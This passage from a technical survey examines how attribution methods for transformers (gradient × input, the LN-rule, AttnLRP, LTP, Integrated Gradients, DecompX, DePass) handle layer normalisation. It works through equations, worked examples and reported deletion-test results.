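In a post-norm model, the normalisation sits on the residual path itself, so every route passes through it. Totals further down can still be non-zero, because gradient × input doesn't conserve relevance through biases, attention weights and activation functions either.

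Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two trained models, one that classifies film reviews and one that recognises handwritten digits from graphs of image patches. They plotted each example's output score against the sum of its attributions. For gradient × input the two did not match, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated. Ali and colleagues call the digit result surprising and do not explain it. If the digit model is pre-norm, the minus sign in the equation above is one possible reason.

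### The LN-rule

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant when computing the explanation. They work within layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of backward attribution methods with a separate rule for each type of layer. For a linear layer, the standard rule divides each output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to the terms that they contributed to that output. With the scale fixed, the normalisation becomes the linear map $C/s$, and the standard rule gives

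$$R(y_i) = \sum_j \frac{y_i\,C_{ij}}{\sum_{k} y_{k}\,C_{kj}}\; R(n_j), \qquad C_{ij} = \delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. This is the LN-rule. The scale appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

With the fourth feature again as the score, all the relevance, $-1.342$, starts at $n_4$. The four features of $y = (4, 2, 0, -2)$ then receive $-0.447$, $-0.224$, $0$ and $-0.671$, which add up to the score. The first value is the share of $y_a$, and the other three sum to the share of $y_b$, $-0.894$. These two shares equal the fourth entries of the two fixed-scale contribution vectors.

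The agreement is general. Let $w$ be the gradient of the score with respect to $n$, so that $R(n_j) = n_j w_j$. The denominator in the rule is $(Cy)_j = s\,n_j$, so $n_j$ cancels:

$$R(y_i) = \sum_j \frac{y_i\,C_{ij}}{s\,n_j}\; n_j w_j = \frac{1}{s}\,y_i\,(Cw)_i$$

This is linear in $y_i$, so the rule splits over the parts of $y$ in the same way. If the gain is included and $w$ now denotes the gradient with respect to the complete output $\mathrm{LN}(y)$, the relevance of part $y_j$ is

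$$\frac{1}{s}\,(C\,\Gamma w)^{\top} y_j = w^{\top} g_y(y_j)$$

The LN-rule is thus the fixed-scale split projected onto the output gradient. It has the same merits and also ignores changes in the scale. The direction $w$ need not come from a single matrix such as the unembedding, because backpropagation computes it through everything after the normalisation.

Nobody has to program the rule. In a library such as PyTorch, a call to `detach()` keeps a number's value but tells automatic differentiation to treat it as a constant. The procedure is:

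1. Detach the standard deviation in every normalisation, and the attention weights in every head.
2. Run the model as usual. Its output does not change.
3. Compute gradient × input on the result.

This avoids the division by $n_j$ in the printed rule, which would be a problem when a feature is zero. It also makes the gradient simpler to compute. On film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.017 seconds for ordinary gradient × input.

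In the conservation test, the detached version's sums were much closer to the output scores. Ali and colleagues think the remaining gaps come from biases. Activation functions can contribute too, because the procedure leaves their ordinary derivatives in place. For the GELU neuron that receives $2$ and $-3$ from two tokens, the slope at the total of $-1$ is $-0.083$, so the tokens get $-0.167$ and $0.250$. These add up to $0.083$, but the neuron's output is $-0.159$. DecompX avoids this gap by using the ratio of output to input instead of the derivative.

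The paper describes $N$ as the number of tokens in the sequence, but for a transformer's layer normalisation it should be $d$, the number of features. It also describes the mean and variance as statistics over a channel's activations, possibly across a minibatch, which resembles batch normalisation. The proofs are unaffected because they only use an average over $N$ entries, and detaching the standard deviation in a model's own code automatically gives the correct result. However, implementing the printed rule with $N$ as the number of tokens would move relevance between tokens in the centring step, whereas the real operation only moves it between features of the same token.

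### The same rule from a Taylor expansion

Ali and colleagues introduced the constant divisor as an ad hoc fix. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, set out to derive it. They approximate each operation $f$ by a first-order Taylor expansion around a reference point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}(\tilde{x})\,x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

The bias $\tilde{b}_j$ contains every term that does not multiply an input, including the approximation error. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its term $J_{ji}x_i$, and the bias receives the rest.

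Choosing the observed vector as the reference point gives gradient × input, and for a normalisation the bias then absorbs nearly everything. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, which is an understatement, as Proposition 3.2 gives 99.9999%. They expand around zero instead. For the division step $f_j(x) = x_j/g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the standard deviation or the root mean square, they obtain the identity rule

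$$R_i^{\text{in}} = R_i^{\text{out}}$$

which hands each feature's relevance back unchanged. The linear steps, meaning the centring, gain and shift, follow the standard LRP rule. Together these steps assign the same relevance as the LN-rule, up to a small stabilising constant.

At zero, the scale is $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and its derivative is zero, so the Jacobian is diagonal with entries $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Each output then depends on only one input, which receives all the relevance once the bias is omitted. But the approximation is very poor: with a scale of 2.236 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, it predicts outputs about 700 times too large. Adding higher-order terms would not help, because the Taylor series of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon + v}$ in the variance $v$ diverges once $v$ exceeds $\epsilon$. Achtibat and colleagues say that a faithful decomposition should approximate the original function as closely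 as possible. The expansion fails by that standard, and omitting the bias hides the failure. The better arguments for the rule are that it conserves relevance and performs well in input-deletion tests.

Achtibat and colleagues also explain why the lost relevance should not be spread equally over the inputs. An earlier LRP method by Voita and colleagues did this by expanding around the observed vector and dividing the bias equally. The total is then correct, but the method distributes almost all of it equally regardless of the input values, so a feature with the value zero can receive relevance. The rule for the layer below then divides by that zero plus a tiny stabiliser, which makes the scores extremely large. When Achtibat and colleagues applied equal sharing to the softmax inside attention, relevances reached $\pm 10^{15}$, compared with $\pm 4$ under their own rule.

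AttnLRP differs from the earlier method of Ali and colleagues mainly in how it handles attention. The earlier method holds the attention weights constant, so no relevance reaches the computation that produced them. AttnLRP divides relevance between the weights and the vectors they multiply, then propagates the weights' share back through the softmax. Given an input of zero, the softmax returns equal positive weights, which AttnLRP treats as a bias that absorbs some of the relevance. The division step in layer normalisation returns zero for the same input, so it has no such bias.

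### Sending the target backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) holds the normalisation scale fixed in large models that use RMSNorm. The method, LTP, carries the unembedding vector of the predicted word backwards through the network, with activations frozen at their values from one forward pass. Each point of the residual stream then has an "effective target", a direction $t$ that accounts for the later layers. The score of any token or component is the dot product of its vector with $t$.

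A neuron or attention head in these models reads a normalised copy of the stream. LTP merges the normalisation into the weights $v$ that do the reading:

$$\tilde{v} = \frac{\gamma \odot v}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \tilde{v}^{\top} x = v^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

Jantsch and colleagues call $\tilde{v}$ the effective weights. The equation is the fixed-scale split for RMSNorm, applied to the weights instead of the parts. Their printed algorithm starts from the unembedding vector and shows no final normalisation. To get scores in units of the logit, one first has to multiply that vector by the final gain and divide it by the observed root mean square.

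Elsewhere LTP uses its own rules for dividing credit. A feed-forward neuron in these models multiplies two quantities, a gate and a value, and LTP splits the credit equally between them. In attention, half the credit goes to the vectors being moved and a quarter each to the queries and keys, from which the model computes the attention weights. LTP follows AttnLRP for the softmax.

DePass pushes every part forwards, so the computation it needs grows with the number of parts, while LTP needs one backward pass however many parts there are. On Llama 3.1 8B, attributing a set of short factual prompts took 5 seconds with LTP and 15 with DePass, and a set of longer reading-comprehension texts took 129 seconds with LTP and 5,452 with DePass. But LTP, unlike DePass, has to start again for each new target.

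Jantsch and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing token embeddings with zero vectors. They removed the most important tokens, which should lower the probability of the correct next word, and separately kept only those tokens, which should preserve it. The total below is the area under the probability curve for keeping tokens minus the area under the curve for removing them, so higher is better.

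| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Best attention-based method | 19.6 | 72.4 | 11.9 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | $-15.8$ |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

On the factual prompts and film reviews, gradient × input barely beats a random order, which fits the loss of relevance. The table doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, though. LTP and DePass both use the fixed-scale split, yet their results differ widely, so the treatment of attention and feed-forward layers must matter a great deal.

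For components, the results depend on the task. LTP had the highest total on the factual prompts, 123.5 against 92.8 for ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. On the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence, the activation ranking scored higher, 92.9 against 86.9.

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zero vectors are unusual inputs, so they also compared LTP with activation patching, which overwrites one component's activation and measures the change in the output. Across all 1,024 attention heads on the name task, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905.

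LTP does not conserve the logit. The paper reports a normalised residual of 0.73 for LTP and 1.01 for gradient × input. It doesn't state the formula, but if the residual is the gap between the logit and the sum of the scores, divided by the logit, then scores that sum to almost zero would give a value near 1. Jantsch and colleagues trace LTP's shortfall to the softmax rule, whose bias absorbs about 2.3% in each layer, which adds up to 74% over the 32 layers of a model like Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed scale does not cause this shortfall.

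### Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. It seems to let the scale vary while still satisfying completeness. With a zero baseline at the normalisation's own input, the output at the start of the path is just the shift, so the parts' contributions add up to $g_y(y)$, the whole normalised vector without the shift.

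To see how it divides that total, split each centred part into a component along $Cy$ and a component perpendicular to it. The component along $Cy$ is the fraction $\rho_j$ of the centred total, so its contribution is $\rho_j\, g_y(y)$, as under the fixed-scale split. (Here and below, $\epsilon$ is negligible wherever it is added to the full variance.)

For the perpendicular component, the $nn^{\top}$ term in the Jacobian gives zero, and only the division by the current scale remains. At the point $ty$ of the path, that scale is $\sqrt{t^2 s^2 + \epsilon}$. Integrating its reciprocal gives

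$$\int_0^1 \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t^2 s^2 + \epsilon}} = \frac{1}{s}\,\operatorname{asinh}\!\Bigl(\frac{s}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}\Bigr)$$

The fixed-scale split would multiply the same component by $1/s$. Integrated Gradients therefore enlarges it by a factor of $\operatorname{asinh}(s/\sqrt{\epsilon})$, which is 7.25 in the worked example with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. The three methods differ only in how they weight the two components:

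| Method | Weight along the centred total | Weight perpendicular to it | Contribution of $y_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | almost 0 | 1 | $(0.54, -0.72, -0.18, 0.36)$ |
| Fixed-scale split | 1 | 1 | $(1.34, -0.45, -0.45, -0.45)$ |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1 | 7.25 | $(4.70, -4.92, -1.57, 1.79)$ |

Integrated Gradients assigns $(-3.36, 5.37, 1.12, -3.13)$ to $y_b$. The sum is correct, but the second output feature, 0.45, is now the difference between 5.37 and 4.92.

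The inflation comes from the start of the path. Normalisation greatly magnifies the vector when it is near zero, so a small perpendicular addition there would sharply change the output's direction. In the example, the output reaches 90% of its final size in the first 0.3% of the path. Reducing $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-12}$ has almost no effect on the output, but it raises the factor from 7.25 to 15.3, and with $\epsilon = 0$ the integral diverges.

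Programs approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, which brings back the original problem. With 50 evenly spaced midpoints, the first is at $t = 0.01$, where the output has almost finished growing. The estimated contributions then add up to about 4% of the output, and the perpendicular components are still nearly six times too large.

None of this applies directly to Integrated Gradients on a whole model, where residual connections carry some of the signal and the baseline need not be zero. Integrated Gradients did better than gradient × input on all three of Jantsch and colleagues' tasks. A baseline of ordinary size would avoid the extreme stretch if the path from it stayed away from zero.

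### IG-Lens

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, uses path integrals for a different purpose, to find which layers of a network produce the probability of a word. The method takes the hidden vectors at one position after several chosen layers, $h_1, h_2, \dots, h_k$, and a baseline $h_0$, the mean vector over the sequence. A readout $f$ applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax to a vector and returns the probability of the word. The path starts at $h_0$ and runs in straight segments from each vector to the next, and each layer gets the integral along the segment that ends at its hidden vector. The integral includes the normalisation, whose scale varies along the path.

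However, the integral of a gradient along a path depends only on the endpoints. Each layer's score is therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1})$$

which is the probability read out after one chosen layer minus the probability read out after the previous one. Nguyen's default procedure computes exactly this, without any gradients. The sum is correct by construction, as it is for the sequential split in *TPA*. Integrating through the normalisation changes nothing in the result, and the method never has to decide how a normalised vector divides among the parts that enter it.

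The scores also depend on which layers the analyst selects. For the word "is" in a sentence about the capital of Vietnam, the scores in Llama 3.2 1B were 0.029 at layer 12, 0.753 at layer 13 and 0.188 at layer 14. If layer 13 were left out of the selection, layer 14 would score 0.941. Nguyen acknowledges this dependence, and also that the scores ignore a hidden vector's effects through later attention and feed-forward layers. So far Nguyen has checked only that the scores sum correctly, but plans to test whether removing the highest-scoring layers lowers the probability most.

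## What input-deletion tests show about the treatment of normalisation

Holding the scale fixed makes attributions add up, but they could still rank the tokens badly. Input-deletion tests check the ranking, but most published comparisons change several parts of a method at once. Ali and colleagues ran a comparison that changes only the treatment of normalisation. They started from gradient × input and held fixed the attention weights, the normalisation scale, both or neither.

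### How the tests work

Ali and colleagues used two tests. In the activation test, they started with a text made up entirely of a placeholder for unknown words. They then restored the original tokens one at a time, from the most to the least relevant, and recorded the model's probability for the correct class after each step. If the attribution has found the decisive words, the probability rises early and the area under the curve is large.

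The pruning test starts with the full text and replaces tokens with placeholders, beginning with the tokens whose relevance is closest to zero. It records the squared change in the model's logits after each step. If the attributions are faithful, the area under the curve of these changes should be small, because replacing tokens with almost no relevance should barely change the logits.

Other researchers mask the most relevant tokens first and look for a rapid fall in the probability. Leave-one-out removes one token at a time and restores it before removing the next:

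$$L_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. Researchers then compute the rank correlation between these values and the attribution's scores.

The results of all these tests depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes nothing, so having scores that sum to the output does not in itself improve a method's result. If fixing the scale helps, it must do so by changing how the tokens are ranked.

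For example, suppose two tokens contribute $u = (4, -4, 0, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ to a vector, every gain is 1, every shift is 0, and the score is the first feature after normalisation. The total is $(5, -3, -1, -1)$ and its scale is 3, so the score is 1.667.

| | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scale share | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| Gradient × input | $-0.148$ | 0.148 |
| Score with this token alone | 1.414 | 1 |

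Gradient × input ranks $v$ first, although $u$ supplies four fifths of the score. From each part's contribution, it subtracts the whole score multiplied by that part's fraction of the variance, and $u$ accounts for eight ninths of the variance. When the score is positive, the parts that account for the most variance therefore lose the most. An activation test on this example would restore $v$ first and reach a score of 1, whereas the fixed-scale order would restore $u$ first and reach 1.414.

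### Fixing the scale, the attention weights or both

Ali and colleagues obtained the following results on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. Higher is better for activation and lower is better for pruning.

| Held fixed | SST-2 activation | SST-2 pruning | IMDB activation | IMDB pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient × input) | .847 | 2.10 | .920 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights | .855 | 2.02 | .911 | 0.77 |
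| Normalisation scale | .907 | 1.78 | .935 | 0.69 |
| Both | .908 | 1.56 | .939 | 0.65 |
| Random order | .664 | 3.97 | .673 | 2.16 |

On SST-2, holding only the scale fixed produces almost all of the gain in activation. Holding only the attention weights fixed produces little gain, and on IMDB it slightly lowers the activation area.

The pruning results on SST-2 are less one-sided, because fixing the scale and fixing the attention weights reinforce each other. Fixing the scale reduces the error by 0.32 when the attention weights are free and by 0.46 when they are already fixed. Fixing the attention weights reduces it by 0.08 when the scale is free and by 0.22 when it is already fixed. Each change's share of the total reduction therefore depends on which is made first, but the scale's share is larger in either order.

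The other seven datasets show the same pattern. Three contain tweets, two contain dialogue, one contains molecules, and one contains handwritten digits represented as graphs of image patches. Fixing the scale alone improved on gradient × input in both tests on all nine datasets. It achieved 79% to 98% of the activation gain from fixing both the scale and the attention weights, and 59% to 92% of the pruning gain. Fixing the attention weights alone increased the pruning error on three datasets. On the molecules, gradient × input had a pruning error of 2.06, worse than the 1.95 of a random order, and fixing the scale reduced it to 1.65.

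This is good evidence that the treatment of normalisation affects the ranking, at least in these models, which were small even by 2022 standards. The graph models had two layers. For the text classifiers, Ali and colleagues took the tokeniser and embeddings from BERT, and the SST-2 classifier reached an accuracy of 81.3%, compared with about 93% for the fine-tuned BERT-base used in later tests. The published scores have no error bars, so the smallest differences, such as .942 against .947 for activation on the digits, may not be meaningful.

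Gradient × input did far better than a random order on both film-review datasets, so a method can violate conservation badly and still rank inputs usefully.

### Larger language models

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2 7B, a much larger model with 65 normalisations. They replaced tokens with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. This area is large for a good ranking and near zero for a random one. The tasks were classifying IMDB reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia text.

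| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | $-0.01$ | $-0.07$ |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | $-0.64$ | $-3.49$ |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Scale and attention weights fixed | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The uncertainties are about 0.05 for IMDB and 0.13 for Wikipedia, so on Wikipedia gradient × input is hardly distinguishable from a random order. Fixing both the scale and the attention weights, as Ali and colleagues proposed, raises the area to 7.85.

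The comparison has no version with only the scale held constant, so it cannot show whether this jump is due to normalisation, as the results on the small models suggest. Achtibat and colleagues instead attribute the failure of gradient × input to gradients that become noisy in deep networks. Deeper networks also have more normalisations, so the method should get worse with depth under either explanation.

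The further gain from 7.85 to 10.93 can't come from normalisation, because both methods hold the scale fixed and differ mainly in how they treat attention. Achtibat and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that their simplified normalisation rule is faithful. The results show that a method using the rule can rank tokens well, but not how much worse it would do without the rule, because both LRP methods in the comparison use it.

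Gradient-weighted rollout multiplies attention weights by their ordinary gradients, which account for changes in the scale at every later normalisation. On Wikipedia it still beats the method that holds both quantities fixed, and on IMDB it comes close. A method can therefore produce a good ranking without holding the scale fixed.

On images, the rule for ordinary linear layers mattered most. Achtibat and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, where the method that holds scale and attention fixed scored 2.53. Replacing its rule for linear layers with one designed to suppress noise raised the score to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. All three versions treat normalisation the same way.

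The question-answering results also suggest that other components matter. Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the token rated most relevant was in the correct answer. In Flan-T5-XL, which uses standard attention, AttnLRP scored 94% and the older method 91%. In Mixtral 8x7b, which also uses a softmax to route tokens between alternative feed-forward networks, the scores were 96% and 50%. This test assumes that the model relies on the words in the answer, so it measures whether an explanation looks right more than whether it is faithful.

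### BERT, with one normalisation or two

For BERT, the GlobEnc study included the normalisations one at a time, but it compared the rankings with gradient × input instead of deleting tokens. The full set of rank correlations extends the film-review figures given earlier:

| Included in the norm-based scores | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
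| Attention and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | $-0.21$ | $-0.06$ | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain comes from including the residual connection. Including both normalisations as well raises the correlation by only a further 0.03 to 0.06, while the correlations for individual texts have standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.17.

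The choice of reference matters. Modarressi and colleagues took the norm of each token's gradient × input vector, which removes the sign. They computed the gradients through the normalisations in the ordinary way, letting the scale vary.

The deletion tests in the DecompX paper help check how well agreement with gradient × input indicates a faithful attribution. Modarressi and colleagues replaced the tokens ranked most important by an attribution method with BERT's mask token. They then measured the drop in the predicted class's probability, averaged over different fractions of masked tokens, with a larger drop indicating a better explanation.

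| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | .310 | .544 | .366 | .433 |
| Integrated Gradients | .340 | .579 | .381 | .445 |
| GlobEnc | .307 | .498 | .342 | .401 |
| ALTI | .416 | .515 | .355 | .469 |
| DecompX | .627 | .703 | .453 | .612 |
| DecompX without biases | .635 | .705 | .437 | .615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | .494 | .601 | .452 | .546 |
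| DecompX without the classifier | .288 | .591 | .380 | .435 |

(MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and HateXplain whether a post contains hate speech.)

GlobEnc scores almost the same as gradient × input on SST-2, as expected from their high correlation, and a little worse on the other tasks. ALTI includes only the first normalisation, yet it beats GlobEnc on all four tasks. This shows that a low correlation with gradient × input, like the one GlobEnc's norms had with only the first normalisation, is a poor guide to how a method will do in a deletion test. ALTI also replaces norms with distances, so its better scores don't show that leaving out the second normalisation helps.

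DecompX beat every other method on every task by a wide margin. It also did well in the opposite test, in which the model keeps only the tokens that a method ranks highest. On SST-2, keeping the top 10% of tokens lowered accuracy from 92.89% by 2.64 percentage points with DecompX, 7.34 points with the next best vector-based method, and 15.6 points with the best gradient-based method.

The fixed scale cannot explain any of this margin, because every version of DecompX uses the same fixed-scale split at every normalisation, and GlobEnc and ALTI use it at the normalisations they include. Modarressi and colleagues removed the biases, the feed-forward networks and the classifier in turn, but they never varied how the scale was treated.

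Removing the classifier has the largest effect on all tasks in this test. Without it, the score for a token is the norm of its contribution to the last layer's output, and on SST-2 the result falls from .627 to .288, slightly below gradient × input. The split at each normalisation is the same in both versions, but only the version with the classifier measures how a contribution affects the predicted class.

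The sign of the scores probably explains much of the difference. DecompX's scores are signed, so masking by them can remove the words that support the predicted class and leave those that oppose it. GlobEnc and ALTI give every token a non-negative score, and so do the two gradient methods here, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient attributions to norms. On SST-2, masking in DecompX's order cut average accuracy to 40.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the remaining words often supported the other class. None of the unsigned methods brought it below 57%. Ali and colleagues kept the signs of gradient × input, so its weak result here isn't comparable with its result in their tests.

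Leaving out the biases, which include the normalisation shifts, slightly improves the result on three tasks and slightly worsens it on QNLI. Modarressi and colleagues observed that BERT's special tokens receive disproportionately large scores when the biases are left out. The test can't detect this because it never masks those tokens. It therefore gives little reason to choose any particular rule for sharing the shift among the inputs.

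### DePass and masked misinformation

*DePass* reports token tests on Llama 2 13B with two sets of prompts, one asking for facts and the other asking which of two people receives an object. One test removes the highest-ranked tokens, and the other keeps only those. DePass did substantially better than six gradient-based and attention-based methods in the first test. In the second, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

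DePass is the only method in the comparison that holds the scale fixed, but it also handles attention and the feed-forward network differently from the other methods. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from fixing the scale.

The measure is flawed because it takes the absolute value of the relative change in probability, so a removal that makes the correct answer more likely counts the same as one that makes it less likely. A method could therefore score well by picking tokens that oppose the correct answer. The published curves don't separate increases from decreases.

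A more practical experiment in *DePass* tested whether masking input tokens could protect a model from false statements in its prompt. It used a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect untruthful content in the model's hidden states. DePass traced the probe's output back to the input tokens and masked those with the most untruthful scores. The rival method, TACS, masked the same number of tokens but chose those whose own hidden states looked untruthful.

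On factual completions, Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 57.5% of the time without any extra information and 10.2% with a false statement in the prompt. Masking with TACS raised the lower figure to 25.7%, and masking with DePass raised it to 43.1%. DePass did better than TACS for all six models tested on these completions, and for four of the six on a multiple-choice set of common misconceptions. TACS did better on that set for the two Qwen2 models, by 60.1% to 51.9% and by 68.4% to 64.9%. These results support tracing information back through the network, but they don't test the fixed normalisation scale used at every step of the tracing.

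### Leave-one-out and redundant tokens

Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing each token, but Modarressi and colleagues object that it misses the importance of words that can stand in for each other. In a review that calls a film both great and amusing, removing either adjective may leave the predicted sentiment unchanged, so both get low scores. They raised this objection against Value Zeroing, whose developers had validated it by its correlation with leave-one-out. Value Zeroing did poorly in their tests on RoBERTa, which masked many tokens at once, though they concede that differences in set-up may have contributed.

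Normalisation creates this kind of redundancy even without any other non-linearity. Suppose two tokens contribute the same vector and nothing else reaches the normalisation. Removing one token halves the input but leaves the output of layer normalisation unchanged. Leave-one-out therefore assigns zero to each token, while the fixed-scale split assigns half of the output to each.

With other contributions present, the effect is weaker but still large. Let two tokens each contribute $a = (3, -3, 3, -3)$, let the rest of the text contribute $b = (4, 4, -4, -4)$, and let the score measure how much of the normalised vector lies along $a$:

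$$S = \tfrac{1}{4}(n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - n_4)$$

With both tokens present, the scale is 7.211 and the score is $6/7.211 = 0.832$. With one token, the score is $3/5 = 0.6$, and with neither it is zero. Leave-one-out therefore attributes 0.232 to each token, but removing both lowers the score by 0.832. Fixed-scale attribution gives each token 0.416, and these shares add up to the joint effect.

An attribution may correlate poorly with leave-one-out because it is wrong about the tokens, or because several tokens share an effect that removing any one of them does not reveal. Removing tokens cumulatively, as in the activation and masking tests, reveals some of these joint effects, but the result then depends on which tokens have already been removed.

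### What deletion changes besides the token

Deletion tests require inputs that the model would rarely receive in normal use. Ali and colleagues use the placeholder for unknown words, which is rare in ordinary BERT input because the tokeniser splits unfamiliar words into known pieces. Modarressi and colleagues chose the mask token because it was used in BERT's training, but that training masked only about 15% of the tokens, so a text with most of its words masked is still unusual. *DePass* describes assembling the remaining tokens into a new prompt, which moves later words to earlier positions if the missing tokens leave no gap.

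Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that unusual inputs and the choice of baseline can affect the result, so they use the area between two curves. If replacement tokens lower the model's confidence wherever they appear, both curves fall, and taking the difference removes much of this shared effect, but it can't remove damage that depends on which tokens the method replaced.

Replacing a token's embedding with a zero vector, as Jantsch and colleagues did in their tests, doesn't remove its position from the computation. In the first layer of a Llama model, that position's query is zero, so it attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. The attention output, which is made from other tokens, becomes the whole residual stream at that position, and the next normalisation scales it up to the standard size.

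The choice of test may explain some conflicting results. Jantsch and colleagues found that ordering inputs by DePass did worse than ordering them randomly on film reviews, while *DePass* reports strong results on other tasks. The two studies use different models, prompts, replacements and measures, so we can't tell which difference matters.

Replacing a word with a mask also leaves part of the original vector in place, because BERT's embedding of a word includes its position, and the mask has the same position. DecompX's score for a word includes the contributions of both the word itself and its position. The test can't check the part of the score that comes from position alone, because the replacement doesn't change the position.

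Finally, deleting a token changes the scale of every vector its information reached, so the test measures the lost contribution together with the rescaling of everything that remains. In the earlier example with $u$ and $v$, replacing $u$ with zero lowers the score by 0.667, half of its fixed-scale share of 1.333. Replacing $v$ with zero lowers it by 0.253, about three quarters of its share of 0.333. The fixed-scale split overstates both effects, by different proportions, but it would still get a perfect score on a deletion test because it correctly ranks $u$ above $v$.

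## Holding the scale fixed compared with removing a component

Deletion tests check only the order of an attribution's scores. In a pre-norm model, one can also check the size of the score for a component, such as an attention head, by comparing the component's direct effect on a logit with its fixed-scale share.

Let $y$ be the final residual stream at one token position, $y_b$ the vector that component $b$ added to it, and $w$ the unembedding row for the word of interest. The direct effect (DE) and direct logit attribution (DLA) are

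$$\mathrm{DE}(b) = w^{\top}\bigl[\mathrm{LN}(y) - \mathrm{LN}(y - y_b)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{DLA}(b) = w^{\top} g_y(y_b)$$

The direct effect recomputes the scale from $y - y_b$, while direct logit attribution reuses the scale of $y$. The shift $\beta$ appears in both terms of the direct effect, so it cancels.

The effect is "direct" because all later components keep the outputs they had when $b$ was present. Switching off a head inside the network would also change what later layers compute, and neither quantity includes that change.

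### The error of the fixed-scale estimate

Write $c_b$ for the centred part, $c_{\text{rest}}$ for the centred remainder, $s$ for the scale of $y$ and $s'$ for the scale after the removal. With every gain equal to 1, the change in the normalised vector is

$$\frac{c_b + c_{\text{rest}}}{s} - \frac{c_{\text{rest}}}{s'} = \frac{c_b}{s} + c_{\text{rest}}\Bigl(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s'}\Bigr)$$

The first term on the right is the fixed-scale share of $b$. The second is the rest of the change, which arises because removing $b$ changes the divisor for everything that remains.

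In the worked example with $y_a = (4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $y_b = (0, 2, 0, -2)$, removing $y_b$ lowers the scale from 2.236 to 1.732.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scale share of $y_b$ | 0 | 0.894 | 0 | $-0.894$ |
| Rescaling of the remainder | $-0.390$ | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Actual change | $-0.390$ | 1.025 | 0.130 | $-0.764$ |

For a logit, the error takes a simple form. Let $L = w^{\top} g_y(y)$ be the logit without its constant term. Then, for any gain,

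$$\mathrm{DLA}(b) - \mathrm{DE}(b) = \Bigl(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Bigr)\bigl(L - \mathrm{DLA}(b)\bigr)$$

The error is the relative change in the scale multiplied by the share of all the *other* components. The same formula holds for RMSNorm, with the root mean square as the scale.

### When the error is large

How far the scale moves depends on two numbers. One is $\rho_b = \mathrm{cov}(y_b, y)/s^2$, the fraction of the variance that the component supplies, which also appeared in the gradient formulas. The other is $q_b = s(y_b)^2/s^2$, the component's own variance relative to the total. Leaving $\epsilon$ aside,

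$$\frac{s}{s'} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 2\rho_b + q_b}}$$

The ratio is close to 1 when the component is short compared with the whole stream. Most components are this short in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but that alone does not show that fixing the scale does little harm.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the small change in scale multiplies the share of everything else, which can be large. Suppose a head's output is uncorrelated with the rest of the stream and supplies 1% of the variance. Removing it changes the scale by only half a percent. If the other components contribute 20 to the logit, the error is 0.10 whatever the head's own share is:

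| Fixed-scale share of the head | Direct effect | Error relative to the direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | about 100% |
| 0.05 | $-0.05$ | about 200%, with the wrong sign |

So the estimate is good for heads that strongly promote or suppress the word, but it can be poor or even have the wrong sign for heads that barely affect the word.

Making the component smaller doesn't necessarily help either. If a head's output correlates with the rest of the stream, halving it roughly halves both its share and the error, so the relative error stays about the same. For a very small component of this kind,

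$$\mathrm{DE}(b) \approx \mathrm{DLA}(b) - \rho_b L$$

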